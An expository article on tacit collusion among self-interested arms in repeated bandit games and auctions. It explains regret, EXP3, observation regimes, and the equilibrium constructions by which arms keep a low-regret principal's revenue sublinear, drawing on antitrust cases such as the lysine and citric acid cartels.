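# Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions: How Competing Arms Can Divide a Market

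## The game: a principal choosing among self-interested arms

In tacit collusion, competitors keep payments below the competitive level without communicating. Each keeps its own payments low because it expects the others to react if it pays more. Economists study this behaviour among firms that set prices and among bidders in repeated auctions. Since 2017, computer scientists have also studied it in a game closely related to the repeated auction, in which one party, the principal, picks one of several suppliers in every round and receives whatever that supplier chooses to pass on.

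### Repeated auctions and silent cooperation

In the simplest auction, several bidders each name a price for one item, and the seller sells it to the highest bidder. A repeated auction is a series of such sales among the same bidders, who can base each bid on what happened in earlier sales. Suppose that two dealers each value a weekly lot at 100. In a single sale, neither would let the other have the lot for 10, since a bid of 11 would win it. With a sale every week, both may do better by taking turns buying at 10. A dealer who bids 11 out of turn gains 89 that week but has to expect bids near 100 from then on, and the gain may not be worth the years of lost profit.

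Members of a cartel reach such an arrangement by talking to one another, agreeing on who gets which sales, and sometimes paying each other to stand aside. Tacit collusion involves no such agreement. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) write that it need not involve any communication, and that economists call it collusion only because the outcome may resemble that of an explicit cartel. Antitrust law usually bans explicit collusion, but the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful" in a 1993 passage quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

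A tacit arrangement involves no promises, so only self-interest can hold it together. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation must cost a firm that breaks the arrangement more than it gained, and the other firms must find it in their own interest to retaliate. In their basic example, two firms with equal costs share a profit of $\pi$ per period. A firm that sticks to the high price earns $\pi/2$ every period. A firm that undercuts earns the whole $\pi$ once and nothing afterwards, because a price war follows. If a firm values a euro next period at $\delta$ euros today, it earns at least as much by sticking to the high price when $(\pi/2)/(1-\delta) \geq \pi$, which means $\delta$ must be at least one half. Economists can use such calculations to work out which arrangements could last, but Ivaldi and colleagues concede that they cannot use them to predict whether the firms in a given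 industry will settle on one.

Tacit collusion has the same meaning in auctions. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* defines it as collusion without communication about strategies. In *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, Hopenhayn and Skrzypacz study bidders who do not communicate explicitly and can only partly monitor one another.

### From slot machines to self-interested arms

The multi-armed bandit problem takes its name from the slot machine, the "one-armed bandit" of American slang. A gambler repeatedly chooses which of several machines, or arms, to play, learning each time only what the chosen machine pays. A gambler who always plays the machine that has done best so far may never discover a better one, but trying them all costs money. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, mention practical versions such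 as choosing which advertisement to show a website's next visitor or which route to use for a stream of data packets.

In the stochastic form of the problem, each machine pays out at random from a fixed distribution. The adversarial form lets the gambler assume nothing about the payouts, as in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's example of a rigged casino whose owner sets every machine's payout in each round, possibly maliciously. An algorithm that does well even in that casino seems like a safe choice for a buyer who distrusts its suppliers.

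Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms*, replaced the machines with suppliers who have interests of their own. The game lasts $T$ rounds, and each round runs as follows:

1. The principal's algorithm picks one of $K$ arms, on the record of past picks and payments.
2. That arm earns a private value $v$ between 0 and 1. The other arms earn nothing.
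3. The arm passes on a payment $w$ to the principal and keeps $v - w$.
4. The principal sees $w$ and never learns $v$.

The principal might be a firm that hires one of several contractors for each job without knowing the contractors' costs. It might also represent consumers choosing among sellers, where a seller can charge a high price to make money now or offer bigger discounts than its rivals to win sales later.

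The arms know far more than the principal does. The principal commits to an algorithm before the first round, and the arms know that algorithm. They also know one another's value distributions, though only the arm itself sees what it earned in a given round. The principal knows none of these distributions, and when an arm pays zero, the principal cannot tell whether the arm earned nothing or kept everything.

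These assumptions are generous, because contractors in one trade may well have a fair idea of each other's costs but will less often know the details of a client's software. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2024), in *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms*, relax some of them and let the arms make up for the missing information by passing messages to their neighbours in a network. This moves the arms some way towards a cartel. In the original model, the arms never communicate, and during play they learn about one another only from what they can observe of past rounds. How much they can observe varies between versions of the model.

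This game resembles a repeated auction in which the arms are the bidders, their payments are the bids, and the principal's pick is the item for sale. However, an auctioneer compares all the bids before choosing a winner, while the principal chooses an arm first and then sees only that arm's payment. A payment therefore cannot help an arm win the current round, but it improves the arm's record and so its chance of winning later rounds. In the last round, an arm has no reason to pay. The principal must also pick an arm every round, whereas many sellers can withdraw the item if the bids are too low.

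### Regret and EXP3

Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by comparing what it collected with what the best single arm would have brought in. Write $I_t$ for the arm that the principal picks in round $t$, and $w_{i,t}$ for the payment that arm $i$ makes in that round, or would have made if picked. The principal's regret is then

$$\text{Regret} = \max_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{i,t} \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{I_t,t}$$

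Suppose one arm offers 0.6 in each of 1,000 rounds, another offers 0.3, and the principal picks each 500 times. The principal collects 450. Picking the better arm every time would have brought in 600, so the principal's regret is 150.

A low-regret algorithm keeps this gap growing more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, written $o(T)$, even if an adversary chooses the payments. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. For some results, Braverman and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an algorithm is $(\rho, \delta)$-low-regret if its regret is at most $\delta$ with probability at least $1 - \rho$.

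Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the standard example, EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". EXP3 gives every arm the same starting weight. In each round it draws an arm at random with probabilities proportional to the weights, except for a small fraction $\gamma$ of the probability, which it spreads evenly over all $K$ arms so that it keeps trying each one. It then divides the payment it receives by the probability of drawing that arm, which compensates for trying some arms less often, and multiplies the arm's weight by $\exp(\gamma \hat{x}/K)$, where $\hat{x}$ is the result of that division. An arm that pays better than the rest gains weight exponentially and ends up with most of the rounds.

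With $\gamma$ tuned to the length of the game, Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of EXP3 is at most $2.63\sqrt{TK \ln K}$. For two arms, this bound is about 310 over 10,000 rounds and grows only tenfold, to about 3,100, over a million. They also proved that no algorithm's worst-case regret can be of lower order than $\sqrt{KT}$. Their bound for EXP3 applies to payments that do not react to the algorithm's choices. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a variant, EXP3.P, whose regret stays of similar order with high probability even when the payments do react.

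Regret here means the buyer's regret, not that of sellers who set prices with low-regret algorithms. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) shows that those algorithms can also sustain collusive prices.

### What the arms want, and when they stay put

An arm's utility is the expected sum of what it keeps, $v - w$, over the rounds in which the principal picks it. The model has no discounting, so a unit in the last round counts as much as a unit in the first. Impatience therefore plays no part, although it can undo collusion between the two firms that Ivaldi and colleagues describe.

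A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each arm, such that no arm can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. An approximate, or $\varepsilon$-Nash, equilibrium leaves a little slack. Write $u_i(S)$ for the utility of arm $i$ when every arm keeps to its part of a set of strategies $S$, and $u_i(S \mid i \to R)$ for its utility when it alone switches to some other strategy $R$. The set $S$ is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if, for every arm $i$ and every $R$,

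$$u_i(S \mid i \to R) - u_i(S) \leq \varepsilon$$

In this equilibrium, no arm can gain more than $\varepsilon$ over the whole game by changing only its own strategy. A strategy is a complete plan, including how the arm will respond to whatever it observes, so an arm considering a change must account for the reactions it will provoke. The principal is not part of the equilibrium because it fixed its algorithm beforehand.

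If the slack $\varepsilon$ is 1,000 in a game of a million rounds, no arm can gain more than a thousandth of a unit per round, on average, by changing its strategy. A strict maximiser would still make the change, so the concept is somewhat forgiving. Braverman and colleagues use an $\varepsilon$ that grows more slowly than $T$, so the largest possible gain per round approaches zero as the game gets longer.

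### Two arms worth 1 and 0.8

Braverman and colleagues introduce the problem with an example of two arms and a principal that runs EXP3. Arm 1 earns exactly 1 each time the principal picks it, and arm 2 earns exactly 0.8.

Suppose the arms compete. Arm 2 can pay up to 0.8 a round without making a loss. Arm 1 can always pay slightly more than that, and if it does so every round, EXP3 eventually picks it almost every time. Arm 1 then keeps about 0.2 a round, arm 2 gets nothing, and the principal collects a little over 0.8.

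If neither arm pays anything, every payment EXP3 records is zero, so its weights never change and it continues to pick each arm with probability one half. Arm 1 keeps its full value of 1 in half the rounds, an average of 0.5 per round. Arm 2 keeps 0.8 in half the rounds, an average of 0.4.

| Average per round | Arm 1 keeps | Arm 2 keeps | Principal collects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arms compete | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
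| Neither arm pays | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both arms are better off when neither pays, even Arm 1, the stronger one, which would win an open contest. Arm 1 gives up half the rounds but earns two and a half times as much overall. The principal loses 0.8 a round, while the arms together gain only 0.7. The other 0.1 is lost because the weaker arm now takes half the rounds.

Both arms paying nothing, whatever happens, would not be an equilibrium. If arm 2 did that, arm 1 could pay 0.1 a round and draw nearly all the picks to itself. Over a million rounds, the regret bound limits EXP3's expected loss from picking arm 2 to about 3,100. Each such pick loses 0.1, so arm 2 would get at most about 31,000 rounds in expectation, or 3 per cent. Arm 1 would keep about 0.87 a round instead of 0.5. Arm 2 has the same temptation if arm 1 always pays nothing. The threat of retaliation can deter them both.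 An arm whose share is falling can start paying its full value, and if arm 2 does so, arm 1 is back to keeping 0.2. Both the temptation and the punishment are effective because EXP3's low regret ensures that its picks follow the payments.

### Why low regret gives no protection

If every arm pays zero in every round, the principal earns nothing, and choosing the best single arm every time would also have earned nothing. Both terms of the formula are zero, so regret is exactly zero, as it is for any algorithm that perfectly matches the best arm. EXP3 earns about as much as the best arm would have, given the payments the arms offer, so it earns nothing when they all pay zero.

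The phrase "given the payments on offer" causes a problem, because regret holds the arms' payments fixed while comparing different choices, but those payments depend on what the principal picked before. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret loses much of its meaning against an opponent who reacts, because the comparison then involves an impossible situation in which the opponent responds to one series of choices while the player makes another. In their example, the opponent looks only at the player's first move. If the player opened with a certain arm, every arm inflicts the maximum loss in all later rounds; otherwise no arm inflicts any. A player who opened with that arm takes the maximum loss in every later round but has no regret, because all the arms are then equally bad.

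Another of their examples is closer to the strategic game. An opponent who runs the same calculations as EXP3 can give each arm a larger loss the more likely EXP3 is to pick it. This pushes EXP3 towards choosing all the arms equally often, and it loses steadily, although a player who stuck to any one arm would have lost little. Arms that know the principal's algorithm could do the same kind of calculation.

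Arora and colleagues propose a different measure, policy regret, which compares the player's result with what it would have received had it followed another course and the opponent reacted to that. They prove that no bandit algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent with unlimited memory. The new measure also wouldn't help the principal much if the benchmark were still a single arm picked in every round. Braverman and colleagues point out that an arm sure of being picked every time has no incentive to pass anything on to the principal, so that benchmark can be worth nothing.

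Braverman and colleagues prove that for every algorithm with low regret against adversarial payments, not just EXP3, there are values for the arms and an approximate Nash equilibrium among them for which the principal's total revenue is only $o(T)$. The theorem shows only that one such equilibrium exists. The same algorithm may have others in which the principal does well, and they leave that question open. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi remark that the owner of a rigged casino would not set every payout to zero, because the gamblers would stop coming, but the principal in this game has to keep playing.

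The second-highest mean is a more useful benchmark. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) measures the principal's loss against it, because the best arm need only pay slightly more than the runner-up to win. Braverman and colleagues prove that no selection rule can guarantee the principal more in the worst case, and a rule modelled on the second-price auction comes close to that limit. In the example, the second-highest mean is 0.8, so if neither arm pays for 1,000 rounds, the principal falls 800 short of the benchmark even though its regret is zero.

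## First check: what can each arm see?

The threat of retaliation can keep payments at zero only if each arm expects the others to notice an extra payment. Suppliers observe much more in some markets than in others.

### Explicit, tacit and blind observation

Braverman and colleagues analyse two versions of the game. Under explicit observation, every arm sees which arm the principal picked and how much that arm paid. Under tacit observation, every arm sees only which arm the principal picked. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) uses a third version, blind observation, in which an arm sees only the rounds in which the principal picks it. It does not learn which arms the principal picked in other rounds, or how many other rounds there were.

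Bergemann and Hörner (2010), in *Should Auctions Be Transparent?*, report that the London bus route auctions disclosed the winner's name and bid, an example of explicit observation. US public procurement generally discloses every bidder's terms. In auctions of mineral rights on US government land, bidders learn only who won, as under tacit observation. Esmaeili and colleagues give Uber and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as examples of blind observation, because workers do not see which jobs the platform gave to others.

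| | What an arm learns after a round | How a rival's extra payment shows up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Who was picked and what they paid | At once | London bus routes |
| Tacit | Who was picked | Gradually, as the rival's count of picks grows | US mineral rights |
| Blind | Nothing, unless it was picked itself | At most as fewer picks for the arm itself, with no total to compare them with | Uber, Mechanical Turk |

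A published price may cover only part of what a supplier passes on to the buyer. A contractor can also win future work by doing a better job than the contract requires, which award notices don't record. So even rivals who see every price may be in the same position as arms under tacit observation.

### Proof for arms that see every payment

The simplest proof that low regret does not protect the principal relies on explicit observation. Braverman and colleagues take two arms that each earn exactly 1 whenever the principal picks them. Each arm pays 0 until it sees the other pay anything, then pays 1 in every later round.

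If both arms keep to this strategy, neither ever pays the principal anything. The remaining step is to show that neither arm can gain much by switching to another strategy. Suppose the principal's regret is at most $\delta$, and arm 1 switches while arm 2 keeps to its original strategy.

1. Let $\tau$ be the first round in which arm 1 makes a payment, and call the payment $x$. Before round $\tau$, every payment was 0, so the algorithm treated arm 1 just as it would have done anyway. Arm 1 has gained nothing yet.
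2. In round $\tau$, arm 1 keeps $1 - x$.
3. From the next round on, arm 2 offers 1 every time. A principal that had picked arm 2 throughout the game would have collected $T - \tau$.
4. The principal in fact collected $x$ in round $\tau$ and whatever the picked arms paid afterwards. Its regret is at most $\delta$, so

$$(T - \tau) - \Big(x + \sum_{t > \tau} w_{I_t,t}\Big) \leq \delta$$

5. There are $T - \tau$ rounds after round $\tau$, so this rearranges to

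$$\sum_{t > \tau} \big(1 - w_{I_t,t}\big) \leq \delta + x$$

6. The left-hand side is everything the two arms keep after round $\tau$. Arm 2 pays its full value and keeps nothing, so all of it belongs to arm 1.
7. From round $\tau$ onwards, arm 1 therefore keeps at most $(1 - x) + (\delta + x) = \delta + 1$.

Arm 1 cannot gain more than $\delta + 1$ by changing its strategy, and by symmetry neither can arm 2, so the two strategies form a $(\delta + 1)$-Nash equilibrium, where $\delta + 1$ is $o(T)$. The regret bound has to hold for payments that depend on the principal's past picks, since arm 2's payments do. If the bound holds only with probability $1 - \rho$, the cases where it fails add at most $\rho T$ to the expected gain.

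In most rounds, an arm would lose far more than it gained by departing from the strategy. Suppose a game has 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 310, and the algorithm splits its picks evenly when nobody pays. An arm that sticks to the strategy keeps about 5,000, while one that pays something in the first round keeps at most 311 from then on. An arm can gain by departing only in about the last 620 rounds, when it has less than 311 left to lose. The slack in the equilibrium allows for this possible gain.

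The punishment is harsher when the principal's regret is lower, because a smaller $\delta$ leaves the cheating arm with less. Ivaldi and colleagues require retaliation to be in the punisher's own interest, and this punishment nearly is. When one arm pays 1 in every round, the other can keep only about $\delta$ whatever it does, so it gives up little by paying 1 as well.

Under this strategy, if an arm pays 0.01 by mistake, both arms soon end up paying their full value for the rest of the game. The strategy also doesn't control each arm's share of the rounds. An algorithm that receives only zeros could give arm 1 nine rounds in ten without incurring any regret, and the proof would still hold, because arm 2 could not gain more than $\delta + 1$ by deviating.

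### Working out payments from the record of picks

Under tacit observation, an arm never sees another arm's payment, so it cannot wait for one before acting. The arms can get around this if each payment follows a rule that depends only on the record of picks. The rule might be to pay nothing unless an arm has fallen a certain number of picks behind, and then to pay 0.5. All the arms have the same record, so each can use the rule to work out what every other arm should have paid.

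Each arm can then run the principal's algorithm on those payments and calculate every arm's chance of the next pick. Suppose the principal runs EXP3 with two arms and $\gamma = 0.1$, and the rule calls for a payment of 0.5 in the first round. The principal picks arm 1. The probability of that pick was one half, so EXP3 divides the payment by one half to get 1, and multiplies arm 1's weight by $\exp(0.1 \times 1/2)$, or about 1.051. Arm 1's chance of being picked in the second round is then

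$$0.9 \times \frac{1.051}{1.051 + 1} + 0.05 \approx 0.511$$

Arm 2 can calculate this figure without seeing the payment, but the figure is correct only if arm 1 followed the rule. If arm 1 secretly paid 1 instead of 0.5, its true chance is about 0.522, while arm 2 still believes it is 0.511. Arm 2 will learn almost nothing from the next pick about which figure is right.

Over many rounds, the difference shows in the counts. As a rough guide, we can treat each pick as a coin toss. If a secret payment raises an arm's chance from 50 to 51 per cent, it takes about 10,000 rounds for the arm to get 100 picks more than half, which is twice the typical random variation in its count. If the payment raises the chance to 60 per cent, the arm's extra picks reach twice the random variation after about 100 rounds, when it has only about 10 of them.

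A secret payment is worth making only if it brings in more picks, which the other arms can count. A cheating arm can therefore hide small gains for a long time, but not large ones. Braverman and colleagues have each arm respond to the pick counts, so rivals do not need to establish who paid what. The principal's revenue is then $o(T)$ instead of exactly zero.

The arms need to know more here than under explicit observation. In the proof with visible payments, an arm needed to know only that the principal's regret was low. Here the arms use the algorithm itself to calculate the chance of each pick, so a different algorithm calls for a different strategy. They could not calculate this if the principal kept its algorithm secret, as Google did in its search advertising auctions when Bergemann and Hörner wrote about them, but they could still compare their counts.

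### Cartels that see sales but not prices

Cartels that sell to industrial buyers face a similar problem, because each seller negotiates its prices privately. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies firms that can see one another's sales but not their prices. One example is the cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive. At a meeting in 1994, an executive of Archer Daniels Midland told the other producers, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for", provided he was sure of selling 67,000 tons at the agreed prices.

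Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that in a broad class of markets, firms cannot sustain collusion by all starting a price war when market shares become too uneven, however patient they are. Suppose two firms agree to start a war whenever either one's share exceeds 70 per cent. If one firm cuts its price slightly, it becomes more likely to exceed 70 per cent, but its rival becomes less likely to do so. These two effects cancel exactly, so cheating does not make a war more likely.

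With only one customer per period, the plan fails because the outcome alone cannot show that anyone cheated. One firm wins the sale and the others lose it, whatever prices they charge. The strategic-arms game has the same problem, because only one arm is picked per round. *Modeling tacit collusion in auctions* shows that in the game's auction counterpart, where bidders see past winners but not their bids, collusion is impossible if strategies ignore bidders' identities.

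Harrington and Skrzypacz solve the problem by treating firms that sold too much differently from firms that sold too little. In their scheme, a firm pays $z$ for every unit it sells, and the other $n - 1$ firms share the money. Selling one more unit costs the firm $z$ plus the $z/(n-1)$ it would have received if a rival had made the sale. The firms therefore set prices as if each unit cost them an extra $zn/(n-1)$, which is $2z$ for two firms. If any firm refuses to pay, they all return to competitive prices permanently. The citric acid cartel did something similar by making members that had sold too much buy from those that had sold too little.

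Arms that never communicate and have no way to pay one another cannot copy this scheme directly, but they can shift future picks from an arm that is ahead to one that is behind. Harrington and Skrzypacz note that patient firms can use such transfers of future profit instead of money, usually with some loss of efficiency.

Their result about price wars depends on small price cuts having small effects. They also consider buyers who all go to the cheapest firm and choose at random when prices are equal. With these buyers, a price war can deter cheating if firms start one only when a single firm makes every sale, and if that rarely happens by chance. For two firms with a discount factor of 0.9, this works with three buyers per period but not with two. Over a long game, a low-regret principal behaves more like these buyers, because even a small lasting difference in payments eventually moves most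 of its picks. Arms that judge one another over thousands of rounds might therefore be able to deter cheating with a cruder threat than the lysine producers could have used.

### What blind observation takes away

An arm under blind observation knows how often the principal has picked it, but not out of how many rounds. Fifty picks could be half of 100 rounds or a tenth of 500, so the arm cannot tell whether it has received its share. It also has no record that would show what the others paid. Esmaeili and colleagues conclude that such arms cannot collude in the way Braverman and colleagues describe, and they design selection rules for this setting. They also assume that an arm does not know how good its rivals are.

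Few real suppliers know as little as blind observation assumes. An Uber driver with a clock can tell when trips become less frequent, but not whether the cause is a rival or a quiet evening. Hiding the principal's choices achieves little when there are only two suppliers and both know when a round has taken place, because each knows that any round it didn't get went to the other. The principal would have to hide when rounds take place, as well as who wins them, to recreate blind observation.

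Economists have found collusion possible in auctions that reveal almost as little. In *Private monitoring in auctions* (2003), each bidder learns only whether it won. If bidders use only public information, the only equilibrium is competitive bidding, but patient bidders who also use their private histories can sustain bid rotation. *Collusion with (almost) no information* (Hoerner and Jamison, 2007) shows that sufficiently patient firms can come close to the highest possible joint profit, even when they cannot communicate and each sees only whether it won the customers.

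These results do not carry over directly to blind arms. A bidder takes part in every auction, so it can count the rounds and knows when its turn is. If it bids as planned on its turn and loses, it knows someone outbid it. A blind arm doesn't know when a round has passed, and if the principal picks at random, a long wait may just be bad luck. Suppliers who all tender for every job are therefore closer to the bidders in these models than to blind arms, even if the buyer never announces a winner.

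Real cartels that could see neither prices nor sales usually talked. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the lysine producers sent their sales figures to an executive at Ajinomoto, who compiled scorecards for the cartel's meetings. Some members cheated on the reports, and Ajinomoto itself hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. The citric acid cartel had Swiss auditors check its figures. Suppliers that exchange sales data in this way have moved from tacit collusion to an ordinary cartel.

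### Does secrecy help the principal?

Economists usually think that disclosing auction results makes collusion easier. OECD guidelines quoted by Bergemann and Hörner warn that publishing bidders' identities and terms helps competitors detect and punish anyone who breaks a collusive agreement. Bergemann and Hörner find that publishing bids can lower revenue even without such an agreement. In their model, bidders' values stay the same from one auction to the next, so a bidder with a high value has a reason to bid low and make rivals think its value is low. If the auctioneer publishes all the bids, or just the winning one, and there are enough bidders, there is always an equilibrium in which they all bid alike and revenue is low. That equilibrium disappears when each bidder learns only whether it won.

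Some cartels have nevertheless chosen to limit what their members know about each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, cite the isostatic graphite cartel, whose members passed around a calculator and secretly added their own sales, so that each saw only the total. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, which explains this secrecy, each firm keeps to its home market. A firm can detect an intruder there without extra data, but detailed figures on its rivals' markets would show it the best time to enter them. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe a bidding ring that hid the chosen winner's bid from the designated losers because they might have defected if they had known it. Arms whose payments can be worked out from the public record cannot protect themselves this way, because each arm can calculate how much it would have to pay to beat the others.

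Low payments can also arise when sellers have no information about one another. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024) let bandit algorithms play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by undercutting the other but both do better if neither undercuts. The algorithms had no information about the game or their rivals' actions, yet they frequently settled on outcomes that looked collusive. Whether they did depended heavily on how they chose their actions while learning. This is not tacit collusion, because the algorithms could not punish a rival they could not observe, but a buyer facing such sellers would still get a bad price.

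## Second check: can the arms enforce equal shares?

Arms that see whom the principal picks can tell when one of them is taking more than its share. To maintain a division, they also need a way to correct the imbalance and a penalty for an arm that keeps taking too much. Braverman and colleagues construct a strategy that provides both under tacit observation, using only the record of picks and the principal's own algorithm. The strategy is designed to split the rounds equally, so each of two arms should end up with about half.

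### The strategy for two arms

The strategy uses two constants, which depend on the number of rounds $T$ and the principal's regret bound $\delta$:

$$\theta = \sqrt{\delta/T}, \qquad B = 6\sqrt{T\delta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a small payment, and $B$ is the largest lead that an arm will tolerate in its rival. In each round, arm 1 does the following, and arm 2 does the same with the roles reversed:

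1. If arm 1 has ever been more than $B$ picks behind arm 2, it offers its full value in this round and in every later one.
2. Otherwise, arm 1 works out from the record of picks how likely the principal is to pick each arm next.
3. If arm 1 is behind in picks and is also less likely than arm 2 to get the next one, it offers $\theta$.
4. In every other case, it offers 0.

An arm pays its offer only if the principal picks that arm. Braverman and colleagues assume an arm's value never falls below $\theta$, so the arm can always afford the payment.

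In a game of a million rounds with a regret bound of about 3,700, $\theta$ is about 0.061 and $B$ is about 366,000. Suppose arm 1 is 1,000 picks ahead and has a 60 per cent chance of the next pick. Arm 2 then pays the principal 0.061 each time it is picked, while arm 1 pays nothing, so an algorithm such as EXP3 gradually shifts its picks towards arm 2. Once arm 2 is more likely to be picked than arm 1, it stops paying, even if it is still 900 picks behind, because it will now tend to catch up without paying.

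### Why neither arm gets far ahead

Suppose both arms follow the strategy. Write $R_1$ for how much more the principal would have received so far by always picking arm 1, and $R_2$ for the same figure with arm 2. Both start at zero and change only in rounds when one of the arms offers $\theta$. If arm 1 is ahead and has a chance $p > 1/2$ of the next pick, there are two possible outcomes:

| The principal picks | Chance | Change in $R_1$ | Change in $R_2$ |
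|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, and receives 0 | $p$ | 0 | $+\theta$ |
| Arm 2, and receives $\theta$ | $1-p$ | $-\theta$ | 0 |

The proof first confines the two regrets to a narrow band, then uses the band to limit the lead.

1. Neither $R_1$ nor $R_2$ can exceed $\delta$ at any point in the game. If one of them did, the arms could offer nothing from then on, and the principal would finish with more regret than its guarantee allows.
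2. The sum $R_1 + R_2$ rises by $\theta$ with probability $p$ and falls by $\theta$ otherwise. Since $p$ is more than one half, the sum tends to rise, and only bad luck can push it below zero. Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a run of luck can go in a game of this kind, puts the sum above $-2\theta\sqrt{T \log T}$ with very high probability. Neither regret is above $\delta$, so neither can be below $-\delta - 2\theta\sqrt{T \log T}$.
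3. The difference $R_2 - R_1$ rises by exactly $\theta$ in each of these rounds, whichever arm the principal picks. It falls only when arm 2 is ahead. During an unbroken spell with arm 1 in the lead, the difference therefore never falls, and the band leaves it room to rise by at most $4\delta + 4\theta\sqrt{T \log T}$. Dividing by $\theta$ gives the number of rounds in the spell in which arm 1 can be both ahead and more likely to get the next pick: at most $4\sqrt{T\delta} + 4\sqrt{T \log T}$.
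4. In the other rounds of the spell, arm 1 is no more likely than arm 2 to get the pick, so its lead can grow only by luck. Luck contributes a term of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$, which is small next to $\sqrt{T\delta}$ in a long game.

Arm 1's lead therefore stays below $B = 6\sqrt{T\delta}$, and so does arm 2's. The chance that any step fails is of order $1/T$, so the arms almost never start punishing each other by accident.

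The principal's algorithm keeps the arms' shares equal. An arm cannot refuse a pick, pass one to its rival, or send its rival money. It can only offer slightly more than the other arm and wait for the principal to respond. The principal responds because its algorithm is designed to find the arm that pays best. The arms can steer an algorithm more precisely when it has lower regret, the usual standard of quality. Both $\theta$ and $B$ shrink with $\delta$, so the arms also have to pay less to keep their shares equal.

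With a smaller payment $\theta$, the principal loses less by neglecting the arm that is behind, so the regret bound only limits the lead to the order of $\delta/\theta$. A larger payment keeps the counts closer but costs the arms up to $\theta T$ over the game. Both $\delta/\theta$ and $\theta T$ equal $\sqrt{T\delta}$ when $\theta = \sqrt{\delta/T}$.

As long as no arm starts punishing, the principal receives at most $\theta$ in a round, so this also limits its revenue to $\theta T = \sqrt{T\delta}$. Its expected revenue is less than half of that, because an arm offers $\theta$ only when its chance of being picked is below one half.

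### What an arm can gain by cheating

Suppose arm 1 abandons the strategy while arm 2 keeps to it. Arm 1 might pay more than it should to attract extra picks, or pay nothing when it is its turn to pay. The same argument covers every such deviation. Let $\tau$ be the round in which arm 2 first falls more than $B$ behind, or the last round if that never happens.

Up to round $\tau$, arm 1 leads by at most about $B$ picks. It has therefore received at most about $(\tau + B)/2$ picks and earned no more than $\mu_1(\tau + B)/2$ from them on average.

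After round $\tau$, arm 2 offers its full value every time. A principal that always picked arm 2 would collect about $\mu_2(T - \tau)$ in these rounds, so the actual principal must receive at least that much over the game, less $\delta$. If arm 1 has the higher mean, the two arms together earn at most $\mu_1(T - \tau)$ in the same rounds, and arm 2 keeps none of it. What is left for arm 1 is at most

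$$(\mu_1 - \mu_2)(T - \tau) + \delta + \theta T$$

where the last term allows for the small payments that arm 2 made earlier.

As long as arm 2's mean is at least half of arm 1's, the first term is no more than $\mu_1(T - \tau)/2$, which is what arm 1 would have earned in those rounds under an equal split. Adding the two periods together, a cheating arm 1 keeps at most

$$\frac{\mu_1 T}{2} + \frac{\mu_1 B}{2} + \sqrt{T\delta} + \delta$$

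If it had followed the strategy, it would have received at least $(T - B)/2$ picks and paid at most $\theta T$, leaving it with at least about $\mu_1(T - B)/2 - \sqrt{T\delta}$. For an arm with a mean of 1, the two figures differ by at most $8\sqrt{T\delta} + \delta$. The strategies therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium in which both the possible gain from cheating and the principal's revenue are of order $\sqrt{T\delta}$, which grows more slowly than $T$ whenever $\delta$ does.

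The punishment here is much less sensitive than under explicit observation, where a single payment of any size triggers it. Arm 2 tolerates any conduct that leaves it at most $B$ picks behind.

### More than two arms

With $K$ arms, "behind" and "less likely" no longer divide the arms into one that should pay and one that should not. Braverman and colleagues therefore let every arm pay a little in every round, according to its chance of being picked. If arm $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of the next pick, it offers

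$$w_i = \theta(1 - p_i), \qquad \theta = \sqrt{K\delta/T}$$

An arm that has fallen more than $B = 7\sqrt{KT\delta}$ picks behind offers its full value for the rest of the game, as before.

With $\theta = 0.1$ and chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent of being picked, three arms offer 0.05, 0.07 and 0.08, so the least likely arm offers the most. The difference between any two arms' offers is $\theta$ times the difference between their chances, and these differences add up over many rounds. If arm 1 has had 1,000 more picks than arm 3, then, apart from luck, arm 3's offers total 100 more than arm 1's. A low-regret principal cannot let this gap grow indefinitely, since it would regret not having picked arm 3.

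The regrets again stay within a band. If $R_i$ is the regret for not always picking arm $i$, the expected change in the sum of all $K$ regrets in one round is

$$\theta\Big(K\sum_i p_i^2 - 1\Big)$$

This is never negative, because the sum of the squared chances is at least $1/K$. The sum of the regrets therefore tends to rise, as with two arms. Each regret is at most $\delta$, so none can fall much below $-(K-1)\delta$, and no two can differ by much more than $K\delta$. Dividing by $\theta$ gives a difference in picks of about $\sqrt{KT\delta}$, well within the permitted $7\sqrt{KT\delta}$.

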